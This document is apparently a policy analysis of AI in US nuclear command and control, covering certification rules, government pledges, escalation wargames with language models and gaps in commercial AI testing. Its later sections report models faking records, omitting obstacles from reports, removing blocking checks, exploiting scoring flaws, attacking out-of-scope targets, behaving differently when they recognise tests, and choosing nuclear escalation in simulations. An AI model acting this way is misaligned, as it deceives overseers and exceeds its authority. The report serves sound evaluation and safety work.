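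The Air Force already lets developers skip source code analysis for a real-time operating system, which schedules a program's tasks, if it meets certain conditions. Among other things, it must have been on the market for at least five years with few changes to its core scheduler, and it must keep programs out of one another's memory. A widely used recognition model with frozen weights might one day qualify for similar treatment, but a frontier model would not, because DoD wants to adopt such models within 30 days of release. A long record is also weaker evidence for a warning model, because years of operation without an attack would reveal little about how it handles one.

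A programme office that can't meet a requirement may ask for a deviation, so none of these obstacles is absolute. The criteria may also have changed. The Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reported that officials were rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new version later that year.

Even a model that met every certification requirement might be unsafe for attack warning, because the rules treat safety mainly as preventing a wrongful launch. If software fails to pass on a launch signal, the Air Force generally treats this as a reliability problem, since the weapon does not launch. Software that detects a serious fault must stop launch signals and return to a known safe state. A warning tool has no comparable state, because its silence may hide a real attack and a false alarm may cause a war.

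### Software that only informs

The surety standards stop a weapon from being armed or launched without an authorised decision, but they do not address whether that decision rests on accurate information. The software criteria apply mainly to programs that handle data used to target, authorise, arm, launch, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon. A program that summarises missile-warning reports does not obviously fit that list.

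Other rules may also apply to warning software. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI 13-550* governs the service's NC3 operations, and some DoD instructions on nuclear command are secret, so public documents don't establish what checks the software receives. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that treats NC3 as a testable system and includes a measured reliability for crews' command-and-control procedures. Testers could use a similar measure to see whether an AI tool helps or hinders crews, but it would not show whether a crew that followed its procedures perfectly had been given false information.

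A tool bought for conventional intelligence is even less likely to face nuclear certification. In the earlier briefing example, neither the recognition model nor the language model handles, maintains or operates nuclear weapons. The managers who bought them followed the rules, yet no certifying official examined the route by which a mistake reached the president.

In a related exception, the Air Force doesn't require nuclear safety design certification for aircraft mission-planning software in its own nuclear forces, because the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. This ensures that a person acts before the weapon has a target, but it protects less well against a wrong coordinate in the plan, which the operator might enter as written unless another check caught it. The same weakness appears whenever an analyst accepts a machine's label and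 passes it on under her own name.

The manual also contains a principle that could help close the gap. A programme office may use continuous delivery for the less critical software around a nuclear weapon system, but the critical software can then only send out its status and must not process anything the frequently updated software sends back.

A ban that strict would not work for nuclear briefings, because commanders need intelligence from outside NC3 and much of it may soon pass through an AI tool. A looser rule could admit this intelligence only with a label showing which tool produced it and a link to the original image or intercept. Someone would then have to check the original before the claim entered a nuclear briefing. This would take time, and commanders have the least time in the crises where the check matters most.

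### The case for AI in warning and planning

Commanders see risks in keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). General Cotton also argued in his 2024 speech that superior information technology improves deterrence by making an adversary's calculations less certain, according to Breaking Defense (2024). In the text of the speech published by STRATCOM, he called the current NC3 system reliable and resilient but said it needed modern technology to keep its competitive edge.

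The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that modernisation must integrate AI as well as replace old hardware and software, and must do so in ways that make NC3 more resilient, ensure meaningful human control and preserve strategic stability. The Institute for Security and Technology's technical primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), notes that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. It predicts that their use will grow because AI can assess enormous amounts of intelligence very quickly.

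The most persuasive benefit of AI is that it could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose officers need six minutes to compare readings from several sensors and software can do it in one. Leaders could use the other five to wait for radar confirmation or telephone the other side. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI in NC3 makes this argument for early warning. Doing without AI also carries risk, because people and simpler machines make mistakes too, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed.

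Leaders may not gain those five minutes. The time would be lost if officers had to spend it checking the software's answer, and it might also disappear if commanders came to expect faster decisions. A crew trial could measure the first effect before purchase, but the second would emerge only over years.

An accurate tool can also be dangerous. The memo warns that if AI could find and track another country's nuclear forces, that country might doubt that it could retaliate after an attack, and so build more weapons. Certification would not reveal this problem, because the tool would be working as intended.

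### What governments have promised

The clearest American commitment that still stands is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A new presidential memorandum can't repeal the section because it is law. But it is only a statement of policy, and it covers how a decision is carried out, not the information that led to it.

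In October 2024, the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The framework published with it prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the rule to warning and advice. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had made the same commitment.

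President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The new memorandum's public text has no clause on nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex within 90 days, or by early September. The annex might restore the nuclear rule, but the public and foreign governments couldn't rely on it because they couldn't read it.

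The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The administration did not present the move as a change in nuclear policy. The privacy organisation EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticises the new memorandum for giving agencies little guidance on protecting civil liberties.

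The rescission left the United States without an explicit public rule, binding on its agencies, that covers both the information used in a nuclear decision and the decision's execution. It does not authorise a machine to launch a nuclear weapon. Section 1638 remains law, and the new memorandum does not revoke the surety standards or the Air Force's rules on human intent. The memorandum also requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is controllable and complies with the law.

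Even that rule might not have prevented the error in the earlier example, because people handled the false report at every stage. The rule barred agencies from removing people from the process but did not require anyone to show that those people had the time or evidence to notice a mistake.

Other governments' commitments are similarly broad. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it uses AI. The same year, Britain, France and the United States jointly told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The joint statement, which NSPM-11 does not mention, is a political pledge and provides no way for another country to check compliance.

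In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement gives China's position on that decision, but not on the use of AI for warning or advice. Russia does not appear to have made an equally explicit public commitment. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

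### Turning promises into tests

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard risk assessment for AI used in NC3 and in maintaining the nuclear stockpile. STRATCOM, DARPA, two DoD policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, would write the assessment together. CDAO and STRATCOM would then put it into practice.

In the assessment, evaluators would measure how often a model invents facts, using data similar to what it would process in service, some of which might be classified. They would test the model with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks and observe how the software and its users respond. Tools that could directly affect escalation would face stricter oversight than, for example, software that models how warheads age.

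The memo also recommends that DARPA and CDAO join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the nuclear arsenal on behalf of DoD and the Department of Energy. The council's members know about nuclear policy, military operations and weapons production, but the memo argues that they need more expertise in AI. The two organisations could use seats on the council or one of its subcommittees to raise objections before the council approves a programme.

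These tests would fill much of the gap left by certification rules written for readable code. But the proposed framework applies to AI in the nuclear enterprise, so a conventional targeting tool could still fall outside it. DoD could extend the framework by adapting the impact statement the Air Force already uses. Before buying any AI tool for intelligence or targeting, the manager would list who receives its output and where they send it. If the list included a nuclear briefing, the tool would need an assessment for that use. The list would soon go out of date as staff found new uses for the tool, so someone would have to compare it with real message traffic every few months.

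The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, is trying to work out which uses of AI in NC3 would be most dangerous or most helpful. Its *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) describes a one-day workshop in April 2025 at which more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society representatives worked through scenarios and considered how new AI might change deterrence and stability over the next five years. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) reports that the institute took its emerging findings to STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in summer 2026. Such discussions can help rule-writers agree on which failures matter, though a workshop can't show how often a particular tool would fail.

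Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues for agreements between states that would turn the broad political principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. As a hypothetical example, two governments could each promise never to treat a missile warning as confirmed until two officers have looked at the original readings from two kinds of sensor. Each government could check its own compliance by planting false summaries in exercises and counting how many its officers accept.

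Checking a rival's systems would be much harder. The Federation of American Scientists memo notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control of one another's nuclear weapons, and no government is likely to let a rival inspect its warning software. Governments could publish their procedures or invite foreign observers to an exercise on an isolated system. The observers would see how the crew behaved that day, but they could not tell whether the real watch floor used the same software.

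## Testing language models for escalation

A language model could pass every test described so far and still recommend force too readily. This matters more as armed forces move from tools that summarise information to tools that propose actions, such as the Maven Smart System. Researchers test for this tendency by having models play national leaders in a simulated crisis and recording how often they escalate.

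### How a simulated crisis works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows the usual steps in testing a model for escalation. The researchers first had eight copies of one model each lead an invented country with its own history and objectives. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it, so their objectives could conflict.

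The instructions gave each country 27 permitted moves, from trade talks through cyberattacks to a nuclear strike, and allowed up to three per turn plus any number of messages. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn the models wrote their private reasoning and then chose their moves, without seeing what the others had chosen. A separate language model summarised the consequences, and all eight players received the summary before the next turn.

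After the game, the researchers sorted the moves into six classes of severity, numbered from 1 to 6, and gave each move in class x this many points:

2<sup>x</sup> − 4

A de-escalating move scores −2, a neutral one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear move 60. The researchers never showed the models these scores. They made one nuclear move count as much as 15 acts of posturing, a judgement they could not base on measurement.

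### What the 2024 experiments found

Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games. No model significantly de-escalated over the course of the games in any situation. These are the results for the situation that began without an attack:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent non-nuclear moves per game | Nuclear moves per game |
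| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

The average escalation score would mislead a buyer, much as a single accuracy figure would for a warning tool. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score in the table, less than half of GPT-4's, but it made nuclear moves and GPT-4 made none.

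GPT-4-Base lacks the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues warn that it does not represent the models companies sell. Its results suggest that this training restrains models, although the comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because GPT-4-Base received a shorter history of the game.

That experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national-security experts and divided them into 48 teams. In their scenario, a US carrier group faces a swarm of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team advised the president in two rounds, with 21 possible actions in all. Three OpenAI models then simulated whole teams in the same scenario, playing 80 games in each configuration.

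GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. Only some of the remaining differences favoured escalation. All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets automatically.

Small changes in the set-up sometimes mattered more than large ones. The models chose more aggressive actions when they first wrote out a discussion between the team's members than when they decided directly. But describing every member as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no statistically significant difference. Testers therefore can't assume that a model will behave as its assigned role suggests.

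For this purpose, CSIS and Scale AI developed the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which measures the diplomatic preferences of language models. A benchmark is easier to repeat after every model update than a wargame. However, answers to separate questions can't show what a model does after its opponent has broken a promise or when the model is about to lose.

### Payne's nuclear crises

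In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 two-player games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

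Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of games (20 of 21) and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), reports that figure. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option that the game's random accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

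The 95% figure may overstate how often the models chose to fire a nuclear weapon. Payne counts any action valued at 450 or more as tactical use, but two options above that threshold, valued at 850 and 950, are threats. Accidents can also turn a nuclear threat into a strike, and 86% of games had at least one accident.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until a player had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one first. Some briefings also encouraged escalation. In one, the players read that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could finish preparing its attack.

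Deadlines may have mattered too. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that this comparison can't isolate the effect of time, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. For example, the fear of a first strike appeared only in games with a deadline.

These results are a good reason to test a model before using it for military advice, but they don't give a rate that a buyer could apply to its own tool. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne didn't use the companies' top models. The three models Payne tested now have successors. Payne, Rivera and Lamparth didn't include Grok in their experiments, and Maven's users now work with it.

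### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame models' tendency to escalate on the text they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to end a war after limited nuclear use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if adversaries believe them. Officials express their doubts in private, and those conversations rarely become training data. A model would therefore have learned many more arguments for escalating than for backing down.

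Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but unproven. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar and said it needed testing. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote both 2024 studies, told Politico that "we don't really know why" models escalate.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the setup of the game causes escalation instead. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. They had models play out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, the researchers explicitly told Red to resolve the dispute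 on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson infer that escalation may depend on a game's objectives and not on the model's disposition, but they say that a few runs of each version can't settle the question. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's models received goals, and they chose actions from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

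The larger studies suggest that neither explanation is enough on its own. Different models behaved differently in the same game, so the game was not all that mattered. In the games by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 made nuclear moves in all three situations and GPT-4 made none. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while the game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities.

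A model's objectives also affect its choices, though not in the same way for every model. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without three priorities from the president: protect US service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to order forces to hold fire, but no more likely to open fire. It seems likely that models learn arguments for escalation in training and that an objective leads them to use those arguments.

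### A test that could separate the explanations

Suppose the headquarters is considering a second tool, which would recommend responses to a crisis. The headquarters could adapt an experiment that League and Dawson propose, running one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times. The model would receive an objective in half the games and set its own in the other half. Within each half, it would choose moves from a menu in some games and describe them freely in the others. Each explanation predicts a different pattern. The percentages here are invented and show the share of games that would include nuclear use.

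| Explanation | Own goals, free moves | Own goals, menu | Set objective, free moves | Set objective, menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The objective causes escalation | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| The menu causes escalation | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| It takes both | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| The model escalates in any game | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Testers would need few games to detect differences this large. For an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 20%, they would need about 73 games per version, according to the formula used for the crew trial. A hundred games per version would make 400 in all. But results from one scenario are weak evidence about other crises, so testers should repeat the experiment with several scenarios, including crises the headquarters expects.

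**Objectives.** Testers should include a third kind of objective, such as "settle the dispute without using nuclear weapons", because real orders usually contain limits. They should also run the same scenario with and without a deadline, which Payne did not do. The rules must not automatically reward escalation, or a model will look dangerous just for playing well.

Payne's menu of moves had 21 forms of pressure or force, eight concessions and one option to return to the starting position. A menu with equal numbers of each would show whether the list affects the model's choices. When models describe moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, people have to classify the moves. Two officers should do this separately, without knowing the model's objective.

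Testers need several versions of each briefing, worded differently but with the same meaning. If nuclear use becomes much more common when "adversary" replaces "rival", the model is sensitive to wording, and testers shouldn't report the change as a strategic preference.

**Model version.** Testers should repeat the games after each update and with other companies' models. This would show whether escalation varies between models, but not whether training text is the cause. To investigate that, researchers could train one copy of an open model on writing about de-escalation and another on the same amount of unrelated text. If only the first became more restrained, that would support Panda and Reddie's explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the original training text caused the escalation. The headquarters can leave this work to researchers because it mainly needs to know which conditions make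 the tool dangerous.

Officers should play the same games with the same briefings to provide a human baseline. Even the 48 teams that Lamparth and colleagues assembled would give only 24 for each of two objectives, enough to detect a rise in nuclear use from 10% to 45% but not a much smaller one. Matching human players does not make a model safe. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 US wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants. League and Dawson add that human players tend to act more readily in a game than they would in reality.

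Before the first game, testers should write down what counts as nuclear use, how many games they will run and what they will do when a model refuses to play. Otherwise, once they have seen the data, they could choose the definition that gives the result they want. They should count threats separately from strikes and should not count accidents as the model's choices.

The headquarters also needs an acceptance threshold. It might reject the tool for recommending first use of nuclear weapons in any of 300 games with orders to avoid escalation. If the tool never did, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence that it recommends first use in less than about 1% of such games. Passing wouldn't justify letting the tool act alone, because one in 100 would still be an alarming rate in a real crisis, and a model might behave differently if it detected that the game was a test.

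### Tools that only recommend or summarise

In all these experiments, the model's choice either took effect in the game or stood in for a team's recommendation. A tool that recommends actions affects events only through the person it advises, so its crew trial should include the simulated crisis. Testers should also record which options the tool leaves out. If all four options it offers are military, the list steers the officer towards force even if the tool doesn't recommend any one of them.

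The game is a much weaker test of the warning-summary tool, because the tool makes no moves. A model that fires missiles when it plays a president may still summarise reports fairly. The risk is that the tool selects or words facts in a way that makes an attack seem more likely, and testers can measure this. They could write cases that each contain ten reports suggesting an attack and ten suggesting there isn't one, and have officers confirm that the two sets are equally important. Suppose that over 200 cases the tool's summaries include 70% of the alarming reports and 50% of the reassuring ones. The summaries would then make the situation look more dangerous than the full set of reports does, even if every sentence in them is true.

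The testers can then add an objective to the tool's instructions, such as "help the commander prevail", and run the same cases again. If the gap widens, the headquarters should keep such objectives out of the instructions and check that the supplier hasn't included any.

A tool can also be too reluctant to escalate. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant, and such a model might play down a genuine warning. This test, like the replays of past false alarms, should therefore also include cases in which most of the evidence points to an attack.

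## Where commercial AI evaluation falls short

The company that developed the model inside a military tool has already tested it and usually publishes many of the results. The headquarters can use some of this work, but it still has to do most of the benchmarking, red-teaming and wargaming described so far. This is because developers mostly test whether a model is safe to release to the public, while the headquarters needs to know whether a specific tool will almost never mislead the officer using it on the watch floor.

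### What developers do before a release

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI published a recent example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September and has amended it several times since. The card covers three main kinds of test.

Capability tests check whether a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI compares the results with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

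Misuse tests measure whether people can get harmful help from a model. OpenAI uses difficult conversations from real use and attacks written by other models. In the most demanding version, the attacker adapts its messages to the model's answers, and the model fails if any of a set number of attempts succeeds.

Alignment tests measure whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. In one test, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

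Fixed tests catch only the problems someone has already thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes supplementing them by watching how models behave during training and real use, and by giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. The auditors can change a task, see how the model responds and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

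Outsiders do some of the testing too. OpenAI's Astra card includes sections on work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. In November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

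Governments have some access to commercial models before release, but developers grant it voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include other leading developers. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. That month, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which shows that such access can affect a launch. The order directed DoD and other agencies to set up the review, so military buyers may be able to see results that the public can't.

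### What a military buyer can reuse

A system card is most useful for the failures it reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". The finding concerns models describing their own tasks, which is different from summarising other people's reports, but a headquarters considering either model for its warning-summary tool should test for omissions first.

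Comparisons between models can help the buyer reject some of them early. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran models through 25 scenarios and measured how often they exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. DoD's GenAI.mil portal offers models from all three companies, though not necessarily these versions. If a model often exploits scoring flaws, a good benchmark result is weak evidence that it did the task.

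Models are hard to compare using their developers' own model cards. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that companies often test different things, and even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed misuse tests came from an attacking model that the company had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's patterns. The headquarters could borrow this method by keeping some of its red team's attackers away from the supplier.

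A test that finds no failures deserves less weight than one that finds a failure. Six days after the Astra card came out, OpenAI amended it to emphasise that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Tests for public misuse

A company that sells to the public has to worry that a stranger will ask its model for help with a weapon, so many of its tests reward refusal. On the watch floor, the user is authorised, and the enemy can reach the tool only through the text it reads. Refusing to summarise a report about a missile would deprive the officer of the summary without hindering the enemy.

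Anthropic has criticised tests that count only refusals. In the company's example, described in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail people who need help. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests, which a military buyer would want to know.

Developers can reply that they test for indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476.

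But an enemy can send many messages. If each of 500 attacks had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be:

1 − 0.9979<sup>500</sup> ≈ 65%

The enemy might not learn which message had worked, which would make it harder to improve the attack. But it might start with better attacks than OpenAI's. These tests also leave out plausible lies that contain no instruction, so the headquarters' own red team still has to try those.

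### Success half the time

The non-profit METR, which also tests models for developers, is best known for its time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR also reports an 80% horizon. Both success rates would be far too low for a warning tool.

METR fits a curve to the results in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, which is five times shorter. The log-odds are 0 at 50% success, 1.39 at 80% and 6.91 at 99.9%. If the line continued that far, the 99.9% horizon would be shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of:

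5<sup>6.91/1.39</sup> ≈ 3,000

That makes it about 19 seconds. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it extrapolates far beyond what the test tasks can support, and a few faulty tasks would hide a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But it shows that a model may often complete a day's work and still be unreliable on much shorter jobs.

METR designed the measure to track progress, and a limited set of tasks gives the most precise estimate near the middle of the curve. Most of its tasks involve software, where a programmer can often run the result, see that it fails and ask again, whereas the watch officer may not know that a summary has failed. A time horizon can therefore help the headquarters judge whether a model can do the job at all, but the headquarters has to measure the rate of rare errors itself.

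### Unclassified tasks

Developers build many of their tests from conversations with ordinary customers and coding work, and they can't put secret missile-warning reports in a public system card. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses US satellite imagery, discusses these limits in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. He wants the government to accredit each model for particular uses, with scores for mission conditions, instead of giving it general approval.

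The June 2026 executive order calls for a classified benchmarking process, but only to decide which models are advanced enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". The process would measure how dangerous a model might be to a computer network, not how well it interprets radar reports. The Congressional Research Service says the order leaves unclear who will do the technical work and with what resources.

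Public tests are useful for screening, because a model that summarises open reports well can probably also manage secret ones, up to a point. Classified tasks are still worth including, because secret reports may use abbreviations and, more importantly here, ways of expressing doubt that rarely appear in public text.

A government institute is the most natural body to fill this gap because it could keep one set of secret cases and run every developer's model on them. Otherwise, each developer would need its own cleared staff and copy of the cases. The UK institute already tests models before release, but it would need watch officers to write the cases and mark the answers.

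### The tested version and the delivered one

Outside evaluators don't always receive the model that customers get. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of a model that Anthropic developed into Claude Mythos 5.2. That version was better at AI research than the released one. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

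Test settings also vary. OpenAI published cyberattack results for Astra that came from a special-access configuration, which it describes as "not the default production configuration". It ran many of the misuse tests with the product's outer safeguards switched off, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores because it had configured those tests wrongly.

Developers have good reason to test a stronger or less protected model than the one they sell, because if that model can't do something dangerous, the one on sale probably can't either. This reasoning doesn't extend to reliability, because a safeguard can make a military tool worse. In MA-Bench, for example, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs.

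The delivered tool may also lack protections that the developer relied on to justify releasing the model. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. On a classified network with no outside connection, the headquarters would have to run such a monitor itself or do without one.

### Evidence written by the seller

Most testing still takes place inside the companies that sell the models, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Even an honest developer chooses which tests to build, and that choice can determine which model looks safer.

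Two tests ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite order. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond what their operators authorised. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked something other than its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

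Astra looks much safer than Sol in the developer's test and considerably more dangerous in the institute's. Both results may be correct, since the tasks and settings differed. But a buyer who had seen only the developer's test would have had no reason to look for the behaviour the institute found.

The seller's evidence has some value, because developers do publish results that count against them. Anthropic's July *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) cited the company's earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low because models had misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The revision is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows how quickly a reassuring rating can go out of date.

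OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors should make its evidence easier to trust. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The larger limitation for a military buyer is that these assessors will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, not the tool used on the watch floor.

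### When a model recognises the test

All these gaps would exist even if models behaved identically in tests and in service. Evaluation awareness is a separate problem because it can weaken an otherwise well-designed test.

Researchers most easily detect evaluation awareness when a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. The share of such cases rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in 2025. More recently, Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade publication.

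Models don't always say when they recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic reports this of Claude Mythos 5, and it now also uses tools that examine a model's internal activity. An investigator with these tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge then decides whether awareness of being tested appears to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such apparent influence in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures can't be compared with Apollo's because the methods differ. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

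In a study published on 3 November 2026, two OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

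All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their behavior depended on what they identified as the test's purpose. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified this as what was being tested, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

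This result is worrying for the watch floor because a model that classifies its input as a likely prompt-injection test might mislabel a genuine contradicting report as a trick and leave it out.

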